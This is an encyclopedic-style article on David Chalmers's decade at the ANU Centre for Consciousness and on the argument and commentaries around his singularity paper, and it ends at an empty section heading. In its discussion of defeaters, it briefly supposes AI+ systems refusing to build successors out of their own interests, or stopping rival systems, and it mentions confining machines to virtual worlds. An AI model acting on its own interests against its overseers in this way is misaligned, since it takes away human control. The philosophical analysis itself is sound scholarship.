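# David Chalmers at the ANU Centre for Consciousness, 2004 to 2014, and the debate over his singularity paper

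## The Centre for Consciousness and the origins of the singularity paper

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher of mind who directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra from 2004 to 2014. The Centre studied conscious experience and how it represents the world. While he ran it, Chalmers wrote *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a long paper about what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people and went on to build machines more intelligent still. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper in 2010 and followed it in 2012 with 26 commentaries and a reply by Chalmers. Most earlier discussion of the singularity had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities.

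### The founding of the Centre

Chalmers studied pure mathematics at Adelaide, began graduate work in mathematics at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and then moved to Indiana University, where he finished a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science in 1993. He made his name with a 1995 article, "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness", and a book, *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Both concern what he called the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processing in the brain comes with experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. A scientist can explain how the brain discriminates, remembers or reports by finding the mechanism responsible, but in Chalmers's view this doesn't explain why experience accompanies the mechanism.

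From 1999 Chalmers taught at the University of Arizona, where he directed the Center for Consciousness Studies from 2002 to 2004 and chaired the programme of its large conferences in Tucson. In 2004 the Australian Research Council (ARC), which distributes government research money, awarded him a Federation Fellowship. According to his curriculum vitae, the grant was $1.3 million over five years for a project called "The Contents of Consciousness".

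The ANU Centre opened in August 2004 as part of that project. Its central question, according to the founding statement reproduced in Conscious Robots' *Centre for Consciousness*, was "how does human consciousness represent the world?" An experience of a red cup on a table presents the world as containing a red cup and, like a sentence, can be wrong. Philosophers use the word "content" for what an experience presents. The statement justified the project on the grounds that research on consciousness had grown very quickly for a decade while the link between consciousness and representation remained obscure.

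Chalmers's posts in these years overlapped:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | ARC Federation Fellow and Professor of Philosophy, ANU |
| 2004–2014 | Director, Centre for Consciousness, ANU |
| 2009–2017 | Distinguished Professor of Philosophy, ANU |
| 2009–2012 | Visiting Professor of Philosophy, New York University (NYU) |
| 2012–2015 | Professor of Philosophy, NYU |
| 2012 onwards | Co-Director, Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, NYU |

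The Centre for Consciousness belonged to ANU throughout. The NYU centre was a separate body with its own events.

### The workshops

The Centre held its first workshop on 15 October 2004, under the project's title. The Centre's *Past Consciousness events* lists Frank Jackson of ANU as the opening speaker, on intentionalism, roughly the view that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Several later meetings covered closely related subjects, including Phenomenology and Intentionality (2007), Introspection and Consciousness (2008) and The Language of Consciousness (2011). Others were on metaphysics and the philosophy of language. At Metametaphysics, in June 2005, the participants debated whether there must be a fact of the matter about whether numbers exist.

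The Epistemic Modality workshop, on 22 and 23 June 2006, was about what might be true for all someone knows. For example, a person who has lost track of the days can truly say "it might be Tuesday" on a Wednesday. The ANU Centre for Consciousness' *Epistemic Modality* lists the workshop's questions, including what "might" means and how this kind of possibility relates to metaphysical possibility, or how things could really have been. Seth Yalcin presented a paradox about "might" statements, and Chalmers spoke on "epistemic space", the range of ways the world might turn out to be. Andy Egan, who also spoke, later co-edited a book with the same title, and Chalmers contributed a chapter.

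A month later the Centre joined the Centre for Time in Sydney for *Time and Consciousness*, on 22 and 23 July. Craig Callender addressed what he considered the best argument for an objective, universal "now", which is that people experience one. In *The Subjectivity of the Present* (2006), he answered that the felt present varies from person to person and depends heavily on the environment, so it may be a feature of experience and give little evidence about time. The University of Sydney's recordings also include a talk by Barry Dainton on the "specious present", the short stretch of time a person seems to take in at once. Dainton commented on Chalmers's singularity paper six years later.

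Philosophical method was another recurring theme. In July 2007 the Centre held a three-day event called *Experimental Philosophy Meets Conceptual Analysis*. Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to find out what intuitions people have about knowledge, morality or the mind. Conceptual analysts, a group with a strong base in Canberra, had long relied on judgements about imagined cases to work out what a concept involves. Stephen Stich spoke on intuition and culture, and Joshua Knobe on experiments about when people attribute consciousness. Jackson presented conceptual analysis as a kind of experimental philosophy, and Michael Smith discussed the limits of the experimental approach. In July 2014 the Centre held a workshop on philosophical progress, where Daniel Stoljar defended "reasonable optimism" and Chalmers gave a talk titled "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?"

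Consciousness and the Vegetative State was the most clinical of the meetings. Brain imaging had begun to suggest that some vegetative patients might be aware, and the workshop brought neurologists and imaging researchers together with philosophers. David Reutens explained how clinicians tell the vegetative state from similar conditions, Malcolm Horne discussed imaging and the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, and Tim Bayne treated the diagnosis as a case of the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know from outside that another being is conscious. The Centre's list dates this workshop 26 December 2008, and an earlier page of the list dates Attention and Consciousness 25 December. These look like the dates the entries were made. Chalmers's curriculum vitae puts the two workshops in March and June 2009, and the weekdays on the programmes fit, except for a "Thursday 16 March"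 that must be the 26th, since the next day is Friday the 27th.

None of the events on the Centre's list, which runs to 2019, was about artificial intelligence (AI). Chalmers's curriculum vitae shows that none of the conferences he organised between 2004 and 2014, at ANU or elsewhere, was about AI either. The first with "artificial intelligence" in its title was Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, at NYU in October 2016. So the singularity paper was Chalmers's own project and not part of the Centre's programme, though he gave a talk on it at ANU in March 2010 and the journal version lists his ANU address.

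Chalmers had other large projects under way. He has co-directed PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, since it began. The index has largely replaced his earlier bibliography of the philosophy of mind and now holds more than two million entries. He also published *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), a volume of his work on consciousness, and *Constructing the World* (2012), on whether someone could in principle work out all truths from a small set of basic ones.

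### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The singularity paper starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

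Chalmers spelled out the step that makes the process repeat. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. As long as each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. But a machine might have the ability and never use it, and Good did not specify how much more intelligent each machine would be than the last. Chalmers tried to address these two points in much of his formal argument that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

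A second idea often travels with Good's, and Chalmers called it the speed explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines as intelligent as humans now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total time is

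2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and an infinite number of doublings fits inside it. Chalmers then combined the two ideas. If each new generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, the *n*th generation has 1.1ⁿ times the original intelligence, and because *n* grows without limit before the four years are over, intelligence does too.

Chalmers pointed out that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but he thought the human brain was unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so machines could still far exceed human capacity in a fairly short time. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could also occur separately. Machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, and a series of more intelligent machines might arrive at a steady pace.

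The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and spread it with a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized it with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Chalmers distinguished three uses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any situation in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, as in the four-year calculation. The core sense, which lies between these two, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes or anything becomes infinite. Chalmers used the word only in the core sense. This makes his thesis easier to assess, because the loose sense is too vague to argue about and the strict sense conflicts with physical limits.

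### From Indiana to the Singularity Summit

Chalmers had the idea for nearly twenty years before he wrote about it at length. In his reply to the commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he traced it to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana. He wrote that it felt like his own discovery, though he had probably absorbed it from others and had certainly met it in *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1996 he argued for the possibility on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Doug Lenat. A year later he came across the word "singularity", and the combination of the two explosions, on Yudkowsky's website. He was fascinated by the thought there that all of human history might converge on a single point, and in 2012 he admitted he was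 somewhat disappointed that later discussions had left it out.

An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted Chalmers to work out his views on the singularity. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an independent organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, held the meeting in New York on 3 and 4 October. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) billed him as director of the ANU Centre, and his talk was called "Simulation and the Singularity". Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that he rejected brain emulation, the close simulation of a working brain, as the route to superintelligent AI, and proposed evolving AI from programs placed in a simulation. The paper gives emulation a larger role, as his first reason for expecting human-level AI. An attendee writing for Discover remembered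 a funny talk in which Chalmers "admitted he was an outsider", and The New Atlantis, which blogged the whole event, put the recording among the three best.

His curriculum vitae then lists talks on the material at the West Point military academy in the same month, the City University of New York (CUNY) in November, New Delhi in January 2010, ANU in March, Tucson in April and Oxford in May, where he was also giving the six John Locke Lectures that led to *Constructing the World*. Shortly before Tucson he put a draft online. In the announcement, which Integral Options' *David Chalmers* (2010) reprinted, he asked for comments and described himself as "still an amateur on these topics". He later revised the draft, which credits Vinge's 1993 essay with introducing the word "singularity"; the published paper moves the date back to 1983.

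Chalmers did not present the main ideas as new. He wanted to put them on a more rigorous footing and to bring them to academic philosophers and scientists, who had mostly ignored them. He wrote out the case in premises and conclusions so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premise to deny and what denying it would entail. Good was an eminent academic, yet his article had drawn little response. Chalmers named a few exceptions to this neglect, among them Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied large-scale risks. He suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put other academics off, and he thought this a pity, because an intelligence explosion might bring cures for all known diseases or the end of the human race. The subject also raises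 questions that philosophers already study. Whether the outcome would be good depends partly on how intelligence relates to values, and whether people could share in it depends on whether a person would survive uploading, the transfer of brain processes to a computer.

People who already worked on AI risk contributed to the paper from the start. The Singularity Institute provided the occasion for it, and the institute's researcher Carl Shulman commented on the text. The Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* records that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics jointly organised the Oxford talk. On the internet forums where people concerned with AI risk met, readers were most pleased that they could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind. Still, some disliked the word "singularity", and some doubted that anyone would confine a useful machine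 to a virtual world, one of the precautions Chalmers examined.

Other responses were less favourable. After the CUNY talk, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) attributed Chalmers's views to too much science fiction. Integral Options called the whole idea "a load of crap", arguing that emotion and personal identity need a living body. That objection applies to conscious or humanlike machines, but it has less force against Good's argument, which concerns only what machines can design.

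### The special issues of 2012

Uziel Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls talking with Chalmers in April 2010 at one of the "end of consciousness" parties that close the Tucson conference. They agreed that the singularity talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and Awret became its guest editor. The plan was to ask philosophers, AI researchers, cognitive scientists, biologists, futurists and science fiction writers for commentaries, and to have Chalmers answer them. The journal had run a similar symposium on his hard-problem paper over four special issues between 1995 and 1997, and the resulting book also contained 26 pieces by other people.

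Awret took both invited and submitted papers and soon had enough for two issues. His introduction to the first issue lists fourteen articles in it and ten for the second. Articles by Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart, which he does not list, brought the total to 26. Two articles had two authors each, making 28 contributors. By Chalmers's count, nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The rest included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. Chalmers was pleased with the mixture because he had written the paper partly to reach a wider audience. The contributors' views ranged from confident belief in a coming singularity to flat rejection of the idea.

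Damien Broderick, one of the commentators, and Russell Blackford included the pages on uploading from the exchange in a 2014 collection, under the title *Mind Uploading*. Awret published the symposium as a book in 2016.

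## Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

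1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI.
2. Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concluded that AI++ will exist before too long. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he still loosely counted as within centuries.

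These limits are much more cautious than earlier forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from the growth of computing power, because he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but he put the probability that it would come before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The argument does not require AI by 2100, since the equivalence premise would still be true if AI arrived in 2250.

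Chalmers qualifies every premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". When he presented the argument at CUNY in 2009, Rationally Speaking objected that this reduced it to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". The paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on research could be a defeater. If machines more intelligent than people turned out to be impossible, the argument would be wrong, but this would not count as a defeater, because no one would have had the capacity to build them.

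### Why there should be human-level AI

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. By a machine he meant a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. An emulation need only approximately reproduce the brain's patterns of behaviour, and he thought this possible because a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. He expected it before long because knowledge of biological machines was growing steadily and he had allowed centuries for it.

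Several well-known critics of AI would reject part of this argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, that no machine can match a human. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers believed they were all mistaken, but his argument could still hold if Dreyfus and Penrose are right about computation, because it doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

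The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block worried instead that a system could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A machine that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

The remaining possibility is that something nonphysical acts on the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, so he could not simply dismiss this. He did not regard the matter as settled, but he saw little evidence for a kind of dualism that would prevent emulation. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he saw little reason to think that its role could not be emulated.

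His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of doubts like these and relied mainly on the emulation argument to support the premise.

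Neither argument shows how AI will come about. Besides emulation and artificial evolution, Chalmers listed direct programming, in which people write the whole program, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from a suitable environment. Of these routes, he doubted only that direct programming would succeed. He acknowledged that every route had proved surprisingly hard, and that the failure of earlier predictions, many of them reasonable at the time, should lower anyone's confidence.

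### From AI to AI+

The case for the extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces AI, by definition people will soon be able to improve it and get AI+. The claim that AI will come from an extendible method needs support.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Chalmers gave the example of biological reproduction, since improving reproduction doesn't make children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because greater accuracy only makes an emulation more like the original brain, and beyond a certain point this adds no intelligence. Machine learning seems easier to extend to greater intelligence, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Artificial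 evolution and ordinary programs also leave room for improvement.

This leaves a gap in the argument, because emulation, the route that best supports the equivalence premise, doesn't by itself lead to AI+. Chalmers filled the gap by arguing that emulation would soon help researchers find an extendible method. They could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, experiment with changes to them, and learn from them how thinking works. This is a plausible prediction about research, but it doesn't follow from the definition of an extendible method.

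As Chalmers stressed in 2012, the argument also needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility, because the extension premise covers just the distance from average human intelligence to slightly above that of the most intelligent human.

People might also reach AI+ by enhancing their brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers defined human-level intelligence by present-day standards and treated brains with nonbiological parts as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person with implants would count as AI+. He expected such enhancement to be at most an early stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core would limit the speed and perhaps the kinds of thinking.

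### From AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise is where Good's argument comes in. Chalmers turned it into a mathematical induction, a proof that something holds at every step because it holds at the first step and each step guarantees the next. Call the first AI+ AI(1) and its creator AI(0), and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. The induction then goes as follows:

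- AI(0) had the capacity to create AI(1), which is more intelligent than AI(0) by δ.
- A significantly more intelligent designer can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that the lesser designer can create.
- So AI(1) can create a system at least δ above AI(1) itself. Absent defeaters it will do so, and the new system is AI(2).
- The same reasoning takes AI(2) to AI(3), and in general AI(n) to AI(n+1).

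If the series continues long enough, it reaches AI++. The claim about better designers is the only part of the argument that isn't a definition or a logical step. It rests on an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

How much depends on this thesis becomes clear with numbers. Let δ be a ratio, so that each generation is at least δ times as intelligent as its creator, and suppose that superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers used for illustration. With δ = 1.1, the number of generations needed is

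log 100 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the 49th generation passes the mark. With δ = 2 it would take only seven. But a designer that is 10% better might produce a successor that is only 5% better than itself, which then produces one only 2.5% better, and so on. The total gain would then be

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The series never ends, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. The gains could also shrink more slowly. If they were 10%, then a half of 10%, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

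| Gain in successive generations | Level after 10 generations | Level after 49 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.59 | 107 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.55 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for some type of system and for a limited number of generations. His argument works if people can create an AI+ of a particular type, and systems of that type can keep producing better ones of the same type for, say, 100 generations. A steady gain of just under 5% per generation would then yield a hundredfold increase. The process could even start below the human level, if someone built a less intelligent system that was good at improving itself.

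The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admitted that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose a machine scores 10 and each successor scores 10% more. On a second scale, which takes the base-10 logarithm of the score, the first machine scores 1 and each successor adds about 0.04. The first gain on this scale is about 4%, but the 49th is only 1.4%. Over those 49 steps, the same machines improve about a hundredfold on the first scale and threefold on the second. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, and that measure has risen exponentially.

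Chalmers answered by allowing only scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for the top of the series to count as far beyond human. This restriction is reasonable, but it means nobody can test the proportionality thesis without first deciding what a 10% gain in intelligence is. But taking logarithms doesn't change whether growth has a limit. On either scale, intelligence eventually passes any level if the gains stay at 10%, and levels off if each percentage gain is half the one before.

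The time this takes depends on how long each generation lasts. At one year each, 49 generations take 49 years, and at one month each, they take about four. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumed that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than human brains. Ord thinks it unlikely that the time per generation can shrink to zero, since some improvements, such as a new technology for making chips, take years. With a minimum time per generation and a fixed percentage gain, growth is exponential but never infinite. Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" allows this.

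In 2012 Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Since then, Thorstad (2024) has argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support, while Tom Davidson and a co-author have defended strong growth assumptions in *Rebooting the Singularity*.

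### The argument without "intelligence"

Some researchers deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, or that a measure designed for humans could apply to machines. Chalmers therefore gave a second version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. H is a capacity people care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, then G will explode unless something prevents it, and so will H.

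To make this precise, let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, under two conditions:

- G′(humans) > G(humans).
- Among the later systems in the series, if a has more G than b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The second condition is the proportionality thesis restated for G. If the first new system has δ times as much G as humans, it can create one with at least δ² times as much as humans, and the *n*th system can have at least δⁿ times as much.

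The link between G and H can be looser, because Chalmers required only that H pass any given level once G is high enough. In his example, a hundredfold increase in H needs a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations instead of 49 if G grows 10% per generation. A much weaker link would also meet his requirement. If H rose only as the logarithm of G, then raising H from 1 to 100 would mean raising G from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰, which would take almost 2,400 generations. An explosion in programming ability could then bring very slow progress in the capacity people care about.

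Chalmers knew that the link might be weak. He found it easier to believe that scientific ability would rise with a self-amplifying capacity than that happiness would. But a better designer might be better at creating happy systems without being happier itself, so G could also increase H indirectly if the designers chose to create systems with more H.

This version of the argument avoids the dispute over the word "intelligence" and lets people ask about one capacity at a time. It isn't easier to prove, since someone still has to find a capacity that amplifies itself and show which other capacities increase with it.

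### What could stop an intelligence explosion

Chalmers summed up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that systems actually use their capacities. Each of the three could fail because of what he called structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively.

A structural obstacle would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. Humans might be close to the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain might be smaller than the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%). Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit, and he took his arguments for AI and AI+ as reasons to think that humans can start the process. He considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle, but he expected a 10% gain in ability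 to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next gain larger than 10%. He argued that small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, could design a computer, while an average person could not. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show a gain in design ability being passed on and increased, because Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

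Chalmers also considered whether a process of small improvements might get stuck at a point where every small change makes the system worse. He thought this unlikely because intelligence can vary in so many ways that there should usually be some way to improve it. A designer can also identify a promising kind of system that is quite different from the current one and build it directly, which he called "hill-leaping". If gains in intelligence ran out, much faster machines could still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

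A correlation obstacle would mean that one capacity explodes but little else improves with it. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers thought it was an open question whether this would happen, but he suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make any explosion interesting.

Chalmers thought the manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, were the most serious of the three kinds of obstacle. Some are situational, such as a shortage of energy or money, or a war or an accident with advanced technology that ends progress before anyone builds AI or AI+. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, but Chalmers expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thought these systems would probably find more.

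Other defeaters are motivational, and Chalmers judged these the most likely. As the prospect came closer, most people might not want to create AI or AI+, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they realised that successors would not be in their interests. Chalmers accepted that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater systems might well be enough to keep the process going if it were the first AI+, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop one that came later.

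Chalmers thought a government ban on AI might not succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first. He also thought it far from obvious that any defeater would occur.

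## Objections to the argument, and Chalmers's replies

In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries by their attitude to the singularity. By his rough count, four endorsed it wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. These add up to 25 because his lists leave out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly about consciousness. Chalmers had hoped that anyone who rejected the conclusion would say which premise was wrong, and he judged that this had partly happened. Of the seven who rejected the singularity, only three engaged with his arguments in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, doubted the premise that there will be human-level AI. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted the step from AI+ to AI++, and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that at least one premise had to be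 false.

### Whether people can build human-level AI

Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon, and that artificial evolution may need more complexity than people can reproduce. Chalmers replied with what he admitted were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how these change. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These estimates don't refute Plotnitsky, but a sceptic would still have to explain what about the brain would prevent emulation after three centuries of research.

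Three other sceptics thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield said this was understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing. Someone who thinks intelligence is understanding can read "intelligence" as "understanding" in every premise, and the argument still works. Engineers could also give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This answers the objection that AI must lack a body or culture, though it may slow an intelligence explosion. A system that learns through a physical body, or by living among people, can't learn much faster than events around it happen. A simulated world avoids the delay but needs more computing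 power.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that existing AI was so limited that human-level AI must be far off, and that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers thought the first point counted against forecasts that human-level AI would arrive within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly against a forecast of centuries. To the second, he replied that researchers could copy a brain by brute force before they understood it, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

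Later events support Chalmers on the second point. Machine learning has produced systems that write software and prove new theorems, though their designers had no complete theory of human thought. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, which now looks cautious. But these systems didn't come from brain emulation, which was his main support for the premise.

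Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and no Turing machine can solve certain problems, such as deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop. A "super-Turing" system could solve some of these problems. Bringsjord argued that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argued that people are already super-Turing and that AI can't be, so AI can't even match them.

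Chalmers replied that Bringsjord, in his main argument, confuses intelligence with computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be Turing-level systems, yet they differ enormously in intelligence, and the argument doesn't show that people are near the top of that class. The theorem about creation also covers only what a machine can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI that could manipulate them might use them to build a super-Turing machine. In response to the second argument, Chalmers saw little reason to think that people are super-Turing. If they are, their brains presumably use such natural processes, and engineers could use them too. The first reply is enough to defeat the main argument, because AI++ is defined by how far it exceeds people, not by the class of problems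 it can solve.

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Bringsjord and Bringsjord made the broader charge that believers in the singularity have neither rational argument nor empirical evidence for it, and so believe on faith. Chalmers tries to supply the rational argument in his paper, so the charge holds against him only if that argument fails on other grounds.

### Whether human evolution is good evidence

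Chalmers's second reason for expecting human-level AI was that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found a problem with this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which they had presented at ANU. Even if intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who evolves on such a planet will find that evolution produced intelligence there. The bare fact that people evolved therefore can't show that evolving them was easy. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers get observed.

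How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them finds she is in room 7. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the whole group. Everyone has a room numbered ten or lower if the coin landed heads, but only 1% do if it landed tails, so she should give heads a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many people. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she sees her room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

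The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would exist if it did. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But Shulman and Bostrom noted that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence, so they asked what follows from the evidence under the self-sampling assumption alone.

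Some of the evidence supports Chalmers. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but nothing guarantees that they will find it in others, so these cases count against the idea that everything after the first nervous systems depended on luck. The nervous system itself might still have been a fluke, as might the final development from a crow's abilities to a person's.

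The timing of evolution also helps in estimating how many very unlikely steps intelligence required. Earth probably had about a billion years of habitability left when people appeared. If intelligence requires *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ, so planets where intelligence evolves tend to complete the steps near the end of their habitable period. With seven steps, only about a fifth of these planets would finish as early as Earth did, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. So there were probably only a few very unlikely steps, although even one could make intelligence extremely rare.

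Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, with one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate they would reach the required speed in 100 to 190 years, which is still within Chalmers's "centuries", but only if the trend lasted that long. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They concluded that the evolutionary argument survives in a weakened form, which fits the secondary role Chalmers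 gave it in his reply.

### Whether the gains compound

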